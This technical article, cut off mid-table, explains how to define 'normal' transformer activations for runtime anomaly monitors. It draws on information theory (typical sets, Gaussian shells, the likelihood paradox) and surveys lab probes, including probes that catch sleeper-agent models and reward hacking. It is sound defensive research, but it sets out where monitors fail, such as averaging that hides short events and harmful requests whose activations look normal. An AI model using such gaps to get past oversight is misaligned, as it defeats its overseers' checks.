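# Defining the typical set of a transformer's internal activations for anomaly monitoring

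## Runtime monitors and the idea of normal activations

A runtime monitor for a large language model is a program that runs alongside the model while people use it and raises an alarm when something seems to be going wrong. Many monitors work on text: a second language model goes over the user's requests and the first model's replies. An activation monitor works instead on activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes internally on the way from input to output. Serving software normally discards these numbers once the model has used them, as Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* explains, so a monitor that taps them gets its input almost for free. (Anthropic develops the Claude models.)

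An anomaly monitor raises an alarm when activations look unlike those of ordinary use, so its designer has to define ordinary activations. One candidate definition is the typical set, a concept from Claude Shannon's information theory. Others use probability density, distance from an average, or a second network trained to model the activations. Nobody can choose the right definition by inspecting the activations, because as lists of raw numbers they are "opaque to a human reader" (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

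### From tokens to activations

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table and gets a vector of $d$ numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step gathers information from the vectors at the current and earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it:

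$$h_t^{\ell+1} = h_t^{\ell} + a_t^{\ell} + m_t^{\ell}$$

Here $h_t^{\ell}$ is the vector at token position $t$ on entry to layer $\ell$, $a_t^{\ell}$ is the output of attention, and $m_t^{\ell}$ is the output of the feed-forward network. The running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Since attention draws on everything earlier in the text, the same word has different activations in different contexts.

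The width $d$ is 2,048 in Meta's 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It is also 4,096 in Qwen3-8B, according to *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026). The larger Llama model has 32 layers, so a 1,000-token conversation yields 32,000 residual-stream activations, or about 131 million numbers.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A monitor computes a score $s(x)$ from the activations on a case $x$ and raises an alarm when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that set off the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of normal cases that do. Lowering $\tau$ can raise either rate but never reduce it.

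In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor from Reflection AI that computes a harm score between 0 and 1 at every token the company's Beam model processes. They set the threshold so that the monitor flagged at most 5% of benign validation traces, where a trace is the record of one session with an AI agent. At that threshold, it caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, where a chunk is a single request, action or explanation within a session. A text monitor built on the Kimi K3 model caught 72.7%. The false-positive rate is measured over whole sessions and the detection rate over chunks, so they cannot be combined into a single error table.

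Researchers often summarise a score without fixing a threshold, using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(X_{\text{bad}}) > s(X_{\text{normal}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(X_{\text{bad}}) = s(X_{\text{normal}})\big)$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC can make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose 1% of normal cases score above every bad case and the other 99% score below every bad case. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold with a false positive rate under 1% catches no bad cases. On a service with a million conversations a day, even a 1% false positive rate means about ten thousand false alarms a day.

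### Rare, different and harmful

"Abnormal" can mean three things, and conflating them causes much confusion in this field. Each meaning makes sense only relative to a reference distribution, the distribution of activations on inputs that someone has accepted as normal. In practice, the designer knows this distribution only through a sample, the trusted data.

A case can be rare under the reference distribution and still be harmless, normal traffic. For example, one in ten million of a service's ordinary users may ask how to decline a noun in Old Church Slavonic.

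A request can be ordinary on its own and still come from a different distribution than normal traffic. Suppose an engineer writes a script that asks the model for the capital of France once a minute to check that the service is running. Each request is harmless and about as common as any the model receives, so only the stream as a whole differs from normal traffic.

A request can also be harmful even though its activations are normal. Suppose an intruder who is one of the service's ordinary users asks how to list the open ports on a server, in the same words that administrators use every day. If the whole context is the same, the activations are the same apart from numerical noise, and no monitor that uses only activations can distinguish the intruder from the administrators. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose cyber misuse as their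 test domain at Google DeepMind partly because harmful prompts in that domain closely resemble common defensive ones.

An anomaly score can, at best, show that an activation is rare. Inferring harm from rarity requires an extra assumption. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) state theirs as a hypothesis that anomalous behaviour produces statistical outliers inside the network. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one set of names ("Alice-like") and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained another ("Bob-like"). They trained the detectors only on easy Alice-like questions, then tested them on picking out the Bob-like cases among hard questions of both kinds.

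Their data show how the assumption can fail. In a science dataset, more than 99% of the correct answers to the easy questions were "true", while more than 99% of the correct answers to the hard ones were "false". A model that correctly answers "false" to a hard question may therefore look very anomalous to a detector trained on the easy questions.

### Why not train on bad examples?

The obvious alternative is a supervised probe, a small classifier trained on activations that people or other models have labelled good or bad. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the baseline version, which fits a logistic regression to labelled activations from one chosen layer. The score is $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the activation, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0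 and 1.

The laboratories that say how they train their monitors use supervised probes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a probe on internal activations that screens all traffic for cyber use. Flagged traffic goes to a separate language-model classifier, and the decision to block combines the verdicts of the probe and the classifier. Anthropic built the training data from exchanges that violate its cyber policy and added attacks from automated red-teamers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from three months earlier, describes the same arrangement, and the production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) also puts a linear probe first. Google has deployed misuse probes in Gemini based on work by Kramár and colleagues. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that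 starts with a "Layer 0" of activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer. In this literature, "probe" nearly always means a trained classifier.

Much of the appeal of probes is that they add little computation. Earlier work at Anthropic found that linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. Alfano and colleagues ran the probe on one additional GPU and measured a 0.6% loss of output throughput.

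This kind of monitor needs labelled examples. Alfano and colleagues trained on more than a million labelled chunks, many of which came from an automated attacker they built for the purpose. They could do this because people know what cyber misuse looks like. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) takes the same approach to reward hacking, in which a model games its grading instead of doing the task. Developers can name that behaviour in advance too, but they can't label examples of misbehaviour that nobody has yet seen or imagined. In the hard version of the problem, which Johnston and colleagues call the online setting, the detector trains only on trusted data and has to catch the behaviour the first time it appears. This is the argument for defining what is normal and flagging whatever falls outside it.

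The need for runtime monitors may be growing. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well observers can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its GPT-5.6 Sol.

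One reason for doubt is that labelled examples may not have to resemble the misbehaviour closely. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents* used models deliberately trained to misbehave on a hidden trigger. It built probes from generic pairs of exchanges, such as the question whether the assistant is doing something dangerous, answered once with yes and once with no. The probes reached AUROCs above 99% without any information about the trigger or the dangerous behaviour. If this result generalised, it would remove much of the case for anomaly detection. But Johnston and colleagues tried a related probe, built from misconceptions and correct statements, on the Alice and Bob models and found it far less discriminating.

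The other doubt is whether monitors need the activations from the model's original computation. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors had access to the computation that produced the answer. Others had only a rerun of the conversation with altered wording, formatting or system prompt. Access to the original raised AUROC by at most 0.014 over the best of the altered versions. With Qwen3-14B, the AUROC was 0.96 on the original, 0.95 when the same text was reformatted, and 0.88 after paraphrasing. All of these monitors used the model's internal states, so the result does not show that reading the text alone would work as well. It does suggest that most of the useful signal comes from the conversation's content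 and that the original computation adds a little. The gain could be notably larger when a paraphrase changed the model's behaviour.

### Choices that every definition makes

"Normal activations" has no definite meaning until someone chooses which inputs to trust, which vectors to record and what counts as one case. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents a tool for running probes on live models. The tool's operator must make some of these choices explicit by specifying which tensors to capture, at which layers and at which token positions.

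The trusted data matter most. If they include harmful sessions, the monitor will treat similar sessions as normal. If they are too narrow, every new use of the model sets off an alarm. Narrow data can also make a detector look better than it is. In the original quirky datasets, every normal prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could succeed by checking whether the name was missing. Johnston and colleagues replaced the one normal name and one anomalous name with sixteen of each, and used different names for training and testing. Detection by distance from the trusted mean then got worse or stayed the same on all but one dataset.

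Kramár and colleagues use a layer from the middle of the model, while Alfano and colleagues allow for several layers at once, with a separate learned projection for each. Some researchers record how much each internal component contributed to the output rather than the activations, and so define normal in terms of mechanisms.

The unit being monitored can be a token, a response or a whole task. Scores are usually computed per token and must then be combined. Averaging hides short events. If 20 tokens in a 10,000-token session score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.01. Kramár and colleagues found a similar problem on long inputs, and one of their remedies was to use the highest token score instead. But with a maximum, any single token can cause a false alarm. If each token in a normal 1,000-token response had an independent 0.001 probability of doing so, the response would set off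 the alarm with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring tokens are far from independent, but a threshold set for single tokens would still cause too many false alarms over a whole task.

### Six requirements

Any definition of normal specifies a region $N$ of possible cases, and the monitor raises an alarm for any case outside it. A good definition for monitoring should meet six requirements.

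1. It applies to a single case. A test that can only tell whether a batch of a thousand conversations looks odd may help an auditor, but it cannot stop one conversation while it is happening.
2. It contains nearly all normal cases, so that $P(X \in N) \geq 1 - \alpha$ for a small $\alpha$, where $P$ is the reference distribution.
3. It does not change under harmless re-encoding. An engineer can rotate the coordinates of the residual stream and adjust the model's weights to match, and every output stays the same. She can also store the activations in other units, or apply some other reversible transformation. None of this should turn a normal case into an abnormal one.
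4. It excludes the cases of concern. Sabotage, deception or misuse should fall outside $N$ most of the time.
5. Someone can estimate it from a feasible amount of data. At width 4,096, merely describing how every pair of coordinates varies together takes about 8.4 million numbers. Small samples mislead in so many dimensions: *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* fitted probes to 48 prompts, and its control was to fit the same probes to harmless topic pairs such as food and technology, since equal accuracy there would mean that the main result proved little.
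6. It survives changes in use and in the model. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, and a definition of normal faces the same risk. Retraining the model changes the activations themselves.

The whole of activation space contains every normal case, but a monitor that used it as the normal region would never raise an alarm. Even if the region must cover exactly 95% of normal cases, there are infinitely many to choose from, and only some of them exclude the cases of concern. The trusted data contain no examples of those cases, so choosing a region requires some principle for deciding which 95% to count as normal.

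## Shannon's typical set

One way to make that choice, from information theory, is to count a case as normal if its probability is about what a random draw from the reference distribution would have. Claude Shannon proved the theorem behind this idea in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) for long messages made of discrete symbols. Applying it to a single activation means treating the vector's coordinates as the symbols of a message, which requires an assumption that can fail.

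### Entropy and equipartition

Suppose a source emits symbol $x$ with probability $p(x)$. The surprise of a symbol is $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, so a symbol with probability 1/2 carries 1 bit and a symbol with probability 1/8 carries 3. Entropy is the average surprise:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

It is zero when one symbol is certain and largest when all symbols are equally likely.

If the source emits $n$ symbols independently, their probabilities multiply, so their surprises add. The surprise per symbol of the whole sequence is therefore an average:

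$$-\frac{1}{n}\log_2 p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(x_i)$$

Each term on the right is an independent draw of a quantity whose mean is $H$. By the law of large numbers, the average approaches $H$ as $n$ grows. This is the asymptotic equipartition property. If the surprise of one symbol has variance $\sigma^2$, Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance of a large gap at any finite length:

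$$P\left(\left|-\tfrac{1}{n}\log_2 p(X_1,\dots,X_n) - H\right| \geq \varepsilon\right) \leq \frac{\sigma^2}{n\varepsilon^2}$$

The typical set consists of the sequences for which the gap is small:

$$A_\varepsilon^{(n)} = \left\{(x_1,\dots,x_n) : \left|-\tfrac{1}{n}\log_2 p(x_1,\dots,x_n) - H\right| \leq \varepsilon\right\}$$

For large $n$, this set holds nearly all the probability. Every member has probability at least $2^{-n(H+\varepsilon)}$, and the probabilities sum to at most 1, so the set has at most $2^{n(H+\varepsilon)}$ members. Shannon concluded that for most purposes one can treat long sequences as if there were only $2^{nH}$ of them, each with probability $2^{-nH}$.

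Suppose a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is tossed 100 times. The entropy is 0.469 bits per toss. Each head carries 0.152 bits of information, and each tail carries 3.322 bits.

| Tails in 100 tosses | Surprise per toss (bits) | Number of such sequences | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.152 | 1 | 0.00003 |
| 7 | 0.374 | 16 billion | 0.089 |
| 10 | 0.469 | 17 trillion | 0.132 |
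| 16 | 0.659 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 0.019 |
| 100 | 3.322 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

The most probable sequence is all heads. It is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails, but there are 17 trillion such sequences. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.29$, the typical set contains every sequence with 1 to 19 tails and holds 99.8% of the probability. All heads is outside the set because its negative log-probability is 0.152 bits per toss, which is 0.317 bits below the entropy. It stays outside as the number of tosses grows, because its negative log-probability per toss stays the same while the tolerance needed to hold nearly all the probability shrinks.

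MacKay (2003), in *The Source Coding Theorem*, lists 15 random sequences from this source. Their total surprise ranges from 37 to 66 bits, around an average of 46.9. MacKay also warns against taking "equipartition" literally. Members of the typical set are alike only in their log probability per symbol. For example, a sequence with 7 tails and one with 16 are both typical, but the first is $9^9$, or about 387 million, times as probable.

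### The Gaussian shell

For vectors of real numbers, a density $f$ replaces the probability, and the surprise becomes $-\log f(x)$. It is usually measured in nats, using natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The average surprise is the entropy $h$ of the density. This entropy no longer measures code length, and it can be negative because a density can exceed 1.

The standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions has independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its surprise depends only on the length of the vector:

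$$-\log f(x) = \frac{d}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{\lVert x\rVert^2}{2}$$

The average squared length is $d$. Subtracting the entropy therefore leaves a sum over coordinates, which Bobkov and Madiman (2010), in *Concentration of the information in data with log-concave distributions*, use as their standard example:

$$-\log f(X) - h = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{X_i^2 - 1}{2}$$

Each term has mean 0 and variance 1/2. With $d = 4{,}096$, the width of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 8B, the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2{,}048}$, or about 45 nats. The squared length has mean 4,096 and standard deviation about 90.5, so the length is close to 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. About 95% of samples lie in a thin shell with lengths between 62.6 and 65.4, and almost none are much closer to the origin.

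Yet the density is highest at the centre, where $\lVert x\rVert^2 = 0$ and the log density is 2,048 nats, or about 45 standard deviations, above its average. Samples rarely land near the centre because the volume there is so small. The density on a thin shell at radius 32 is $e^{1536}$ times the density on an equally thin shell at radius 64, but the inner shell's volume is smaller by a factor of $2^{4095}$, or about $e^{2838}$. A sample is therefore about $e^{1302}$ times as likely to land in the outer shell.

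### Typical, high-density and smallest sets

A high-density set contains every point whose density exceeds some threshold. For the Gaussian, it is a solid ball, which holds 95% of the probability when its radius is about 65.2. The ball includes the centre, which the typical set excludes.

The ball is also the smallest region that holds 95% of the probability, which statisticians call the minimum-volume set. If a piece of the ball is removed, the lost probability has to be replaced from outside, where the density is lower, so the replacement takes up more volume than the piece did. The shell between 62.6 and 65.4 also holds 95%, but its outer radius is slightly larger than the ball's, and in 4,096 dimensions that gives it roughly a million times the volume. The difference is small on a log scale, about 14 nats out of nearly 5,900.

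Shannon ranked sequences of length $n$ from most to least probable and counted how many it takes to reach a total probability $q$. For any $q$ strictly between 0 and 1, the logarithm of that count, divided by $n$, approaches $H$ as $n$ grows. The smallest set with probability $q$ therefore grows at the same exponential rate as the typical set. MacKay shows why no much smaller set can hold much of the probability. Suppose a set has only $2^{n(H-2\varepsilon)}$ members. Those inside the typical set have probability at most $2^{-n(H-\varepsilon)}$ each, so together they contribute at most $2^{-n\varepsilon}$. The rest lie outside the typical set, where the total probability is small for large $n$.

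The difference between the high-density set and the typical set hardly matters for data compression, but it can determine whether a monitor raises an alarm. A high-density monitor has one threshold and flags only activations with too much surprise, while a typical-set monitor also flags those with too little. If someone set an activation to the exact mean of the trusted data, only the typical-set monitor would flag it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue for the two-sided version and build a statistical test on it. The coverage requirement doesn't favour either monitor, since both regions hold 95% of normal cases. A sample is more likely to land on the shell as a whole than near the centre, but it is also more likely to land within a small distance of the centre than within the same distance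 of any one point chosen in advance on the shell.

### Weak, strong and conditional typicality

The definition so far is weak typicality. It checks a single number, the average surprise. Strong typicality requires every symbol to appear about as often as it should. In *Strong, Conditional, & Joint Typicality* (Weissman, Sohoni and colleagues, 2018), a sequence is strongly typical if the observed frequency $\hat{p}(a)$ of each symbol $a$ satisfies

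$$|\hat{p}(a) - p(a)| \leq \delta\, p(a)$$

Strong typicality implies weak typicality with tolerance $\varepsilon = \delta H$. The lecture slides *Strong Typicality vs Weak Typicality* show that the converse fails. A source that emits the symbols 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 has an entropy of 1.5 bits. A sequence of half 0s and half 1s has an average surprise of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1.5$ bits, which equals the entropy. The sequence is therefore weakly typical at any tolerance, even though it contains no 2s, which should make up a quarter of it. With a fair coin, all sequences of the same length are equally probable, so every sequence is weakly typical, including all heads.

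The same problem occurs with the Gaussian. A vector with 64 in its first coordinate and 0 in the other 4,095 has length 64, so its log density exactly equals the average. But its first coordinate is 64 standard deviations from the mean, so a sample will almost never look like this. A monitor that checks only an activation's log density will miss any change that leaves the log density the same.

Strong typicality catches this kind of swap because it controls more than one average. If a sequence is strongly typical, the average of any non-negative function of its symbols is within a factor of $1 \pm \delta$ of its expected value. However, strong typicality needs a finite alphabet, and activation coordinates are real numbers, so a designer would first have to sort their values into bins. Strong typicality also ignores order. Ninety heads followed by ten tails is strongly typical for the 90%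 coin, even though the order suggests that the coin was switched.

Given a sequence $x$, Weissman and colleagues call a sequence $y$ conditionally typical if each pair of symbols occurs in matching positions about as often as the joint distribution predicts. When $x$ is typical, there are about $2^{nH(Y|X)}$ such sequences, where $H(Y|X)$ is the average entropy left in a symbol of $y$ once the matching symbol of $x$ is known. Suppose $x$ records tosses of a fair coin and $y$ is a copy with 10% errors. On its own, $y$ has the same distribution as fair coin tosses, so any $y$ is weakly typical. Given $x$, only the sequences that differ from $x$ in about a tenth of their positions are conditionally typical. The probability that an unrelated run of tosses meets this condition shrinks roughly like $2^{-0.53n}$.

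This suggests defining normal activations relative to their context instead of overall. The condition has to be coarser than the full context, because the full context determines the activation and leaves no variation to compare it with. A designer might condition on the current token, the topic or the type of task.

### When one vector counts as many samples

The coin argument averaged over 100 independent tosses. A monitor that checks one activation has a single draw, so the law of large numbers has to work across the coordinates. If the coordinates are independent, the log density is a sum with one term for each, and the argument goes through with dimensions in place of tosses. In general, what matters is the variance $V$ of $-\log f(X)$, which *Optimal Concentration of Information Content For Log-Concave Densities* (2015) calls the varentropy. Chebyshev's inequality gives

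$$P\left(\left|-\tfrac{1}{d}\log f(X) - \tfrac{h}{d}\right| \geq \varepsilon\right) \leq \frac{V}{d^2\varepsilon^2}$$

One vector can therefore replace many samples if $V$ grows more slowly than $d^2$. If the coordinates are independent and have similar distributions, $V$ is proportional to $d$. The coordinates can also depend on each other, as long as the dependence is weak enough for the log density to concentrate.

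Bobkov and Madiman point out that high dimension alone gives no reason to expect this. They prove it for log-concave densities, meaning those whose logarithm is a concave function. Gaussians belong to this class, and so do uniform distributions on convex shapes. For every such density and for $0 \leq \varepsilon \leq 2$,

$$P\left(\left|-\tfrac{1}{d}\log f(X) - \tfrac{h}{d}\right| \geq \varepsilon\right) \leq 3e^{-\varepsilon^2 d/16}$$

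With $d = 4{,}096$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$ nats, the bound is about 0.0001. It doesn't depend on which log-concave density one picks.

Correlation between coordinates turns a Gaussian's typical shell into an ellipsoid, but the shell stays thin. A Gaussian with correlated coordinates is a stretched and rotated copy of the standard one, so the gap between its surprise and its entropy has exactly the same distribution.

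A change of scale shared by all coordinates does far more damage. Suppose each vector comes from a standard Gaussian with probability 1/2, and otherwise from a Gaussian with twice the standard deviation. The coordinates are uncorrelated, but large values occur together, so samples form two shells, at radii 64 and 128. Surprise per coordinate is close to 1.42 nats on the inner shell and 2.11 on the outer one, while the entropy per coordinate is about 1.77. A typical set with a tolerance of 0.1 nats lies between the shells and contains practically no samples, so a monitor using it would flag almost all normal traffic.

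Shannon recognized this problem for discrete sources. His theorem assumes an ergodic source, roughly one in which every long sequence has the same statistics. A mixed source picks one of several component sources at the start and keeps it, so the surprise per symbol converges to the entropy of that component. A service on which one user writes contracts and another debugs code resembles a mixed source. It is an empirical question whether a model's activations fall on one shell, several or none.

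### Text from a language model

A language model chooses each token from a distribution that depends on all the tokens before it, so its output is nothing like a series of coin tosses. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, nevertheless prove an equipartition property for it, without assuming that the text has stable statistics. Let $p_t$ be the model's distribution for token $t$, given the earlier tokens. They compare two averages over a text of $N$ tokens:

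$$\ell_N = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p_t(y_t) \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}H(p_t)$$

The first is the log perplexity, the average surprisal of the tokens the model chose. The second is the average entropy of the distributions it chose them from. For text the model generated itself, the difference between the two converges to zero in probability as $N$ grows.

The proof uses the fact that, given the earlier tokens, the expected surprise of the next token is exactly $H(p_t)$. The difference between the actual surprise and $H(p_t)$ therefore has mean zero whatever came before, so the differences at separate positions are uncorrelated, even if the tokens depend heavily on each other. The variance of their sum is then the sum of their variances. If no token's surprise exceeds $G$ bits, the variance of $\ell_N - h_N$ is at most $G^2/N$, and Chebyshev's inequality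 bounds the probability that $\ell_N$ is far from $h_N$. The limit on surprise holds if the model never picks a token with a probability below, say, $10^{-10}$, which makes $G$ about 33 bits. The guarantee is then weak at practical lengths. At 1,024 tokens, the bound allows a standard deviation of about 1 bit per token.

In practice the fit is much tighter. Mudireddy and colleagues generated texts of up to 10,240 tokens with Llama 3.1 8B, and shorter ones with GPT-2. In the runs they show, log perplexity stayed within two estimated standard deviations of the average entropy. Llama's log perplexity was several standard deviations above the average entropy for a magazine article and a text written by ChatGPT, and several below it for excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*. Llama had memorised both excerpts. In the *Alice* excerpt, it gave each correct next token a probability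 of about 99%, so the average entropy was only 0.11 bits. Like the all-heads sequence in the coin example, the excerpt is still unlikely to be produced by sampling, since about one token in a hundred would differ from the book.

The theorem shows that the model's own long texts are typical, but not that other texts are atypical. Mudireddy and colleagues support this converse claim with the counting argument that typical strings make up a vanishing fraction of all grammatical strings. But people do not write by picking grammatical strings at random, so the evidence has to come from the experiments, which cover only a handful of texts from other sources.

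Shannon compares every sequence with the same number, $H$, whereas the target here, $h_N$, is computed separately for each text. Very long samples from these models often turned repetitive or ungrammatical but still met the criterion, because the entropy of the model's predictions fell along with the surprisal of the text. For monitoring, a criterion of this kind can show that a text is a plausible sample from the model, but not whether the model is behaving well.

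A fixed target can work for a narrow kind of text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) estimates the entropy per token of 925 short stories from Reddit. The estimates scatter around a single predicted rate, and the scatter shrinks as the stories get longer.

The target also changes when one model scores text from another. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) proves a finite-length bound showing that when model B writes the text and model A scores it, the log perplexity concentrates around the average cross-entropy, which is the expected surprise under A of tokens drawn from B. When A and B are the same model, this reduces to the average entropy. Designers working with activations are nearly always in the two-model situation, because a transformer computes an exact probability for every possible next token but no density for its own activations.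 The designer must fit a density, and the average surprise of normal cases is then a cross-entropy that depends on the quality of the fit. The entropy of the fitted density can therefore be the wrong centre for the typical set.

### Locally typical sampling

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, reject the global typical set as a definition of the strings people would find natural. Plain sampling from a language model almost always produces a string in the model's typical set, yet readers often find the result incoherent. They attribute this to the difference between the model's distribution and that of human language. They also object that the global definition assumes a stationary, ergodic process, and a model that stops for good after an end-of-text token is not ergodic, because no other token can follow.

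Their third reason comes from psycholinguistics, where research suggests that speakers avoid words that carry either very much or very little information. A global average lets one extreme pay for the other: a sentence could open with a glaring syntax error and make up for it with a string of very predictable words. The locally typical set rules this out by applying the test to every token:

$$\left|-\log_2 p_t(y_t) - H(p_t)\right| < \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } t$$

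If the tokens are independent and identically distributed, this set lies inside the global typical set with the same tolerance. In general, neither set has to contain the other. Meister and colleagues measured the difference between surprise and entropy on human-written text and found that its distribution peaked near zero.

Their sampling method ranks the possible next tokens by this difference, keeps the closest ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen level $\tau$, and samples from those. It can drop the most probable token. For example, if one token has probability 0.4 and sixty others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 4.5 bits. The most probable token carries 1.3 bits, which is 3.2 bits from the entropy, while each of the others carries 6.6 bits, which is 2.1 bits from it. With $\tau = 0.2$, the method keeps twenty of the rare tokens and discards the most probable one.

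Human raters gave similar scores to stories that a fine-tuned GPT-2 generated with local typicality and with nucleus sampling, a common alternative that keeps the most probable tokens. The averages were 4.15 and 4.13 on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.02, and stories by people scored 4.12. Local typicality had a clearer benefit in controlling repetition, which stayed close to the human level over most values of $\tau$, whereas the alternatives needed more careful tuning.

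The local set has a serious flaw as a monitor's definition of normal, because it can exclude normal cases. For the 90% coin, a head is 0.317 bits from the entropy and a tail is 2.85 bits from it. If the tolerance is below 0.317, the set is empty. If it is between 0.317 and 2.85, the set contains only the all-heads sequence, and if it is above 2.85, the set contains every possible sequence. Ordinary long sequences include some very surprising symbols, so a rule that every symbol must pass will reject them. Mudireddy and colleagues average the differences over the sequence, which brings the normal cases back in but, like any average over tokens, hides short events.

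## Why unfamiliar data can receive higher likelihood

A high-density monitor can catch unfamiliar data only if the data receive low density. In 2018, researchers working with images found that unfamiliar data can instead receive higher density than familiar data, so consistently that reversing the monitor's verdicts would improve them. Papers on the subject call the density that a fitted model gives a case its "likelihood", and they often call this failure the likelihood paradox.

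### Photographs, house numbers and digits

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a model named Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. Glow is a normalizing flow, a network that turns an image $x$ into a vector $z = f(x)$ of the same length by reversible steps. Training adjusts the steps so that the vectors for the training images resemble draws from a standard Gaussian. Reversibility gives the flow an exact density:

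$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

Here $\log p_Z$ is the Gaussian log density of $z$. The other term, the volume term, measures how much the flow expands space around $x$.

They repeated the test with FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and MNIST (handwritten digits). The results are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density.

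| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, new images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value comes to about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats, per image. PixelCNN, which predicts pixels one at a time, showed the same pattern, and so did a variational autoencoder, which describes each image through a set of hidden variables. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. Images of a single flat colour received the highest density, at 0.589 bits per value. A Glow model trained on house numbers gives CIFAR-10 photographs lower density than house numbers, so the effect runs in only one direction.

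*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) measures how badly detection suffers when unfamiliar data receives higher likelihood. When Glow was trained on CIFAR-10, using low density to detect images of house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.055, meaning that a house number had lower density than a CIFAR-10 image in only about one in 18 comparisons. When Glow was trained on house numbers and used to detect CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC was 0.99.

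The effect does not require a deep network. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10 pixels and got an AUROC of 0.02 against SVHN. The choice of model can still matter. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) used a different kind of flow and got an AUROC of 0.03 on SVHN, but 0.88 when they trained it on images of clothing and tested it on digits.

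### Low entropy can outweigh a large difference

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, trace the paradox to a standard identity. Let $p$ be the density of the model and $q$ the density of the data it scores. Adding and subtracting $\log q$ inside the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(X)] = \int q\log q - \int q\log\frac{q}{p} = -h(q) - D(q\,\|\,p)$$

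Here $h(q)$ is the entropy of $q$, and $D(q\,\|\,p)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from $p$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so it behaves as an anomaly score should. The entropy measures how spread out $q$ is, whether or not $q$ resembles $p$. If the model is perfect, normal data score $-h(p)$ on average. The unfamiliar data therefore score higher whenever

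$$h(p) - h(q) > D(q\,\|\,p)$$

For example, let $p$ be the standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, and let $q$ be a Gaussian with the same mean and half the standard deviation in every coordinate. Halving the standard deviation lowers the entropy by $4{,}096 \times \log 2$, or 2,839 nats. The divergence is $\frac{4{,}096}{2}\left(\frac{1}{4} - 1 + \log 4\right)$, or 1,303 nats.

| Data | Entropy (nats) | Divergence from $p$ (nats) | Average log density under $p$ |
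|---|---|---|---|
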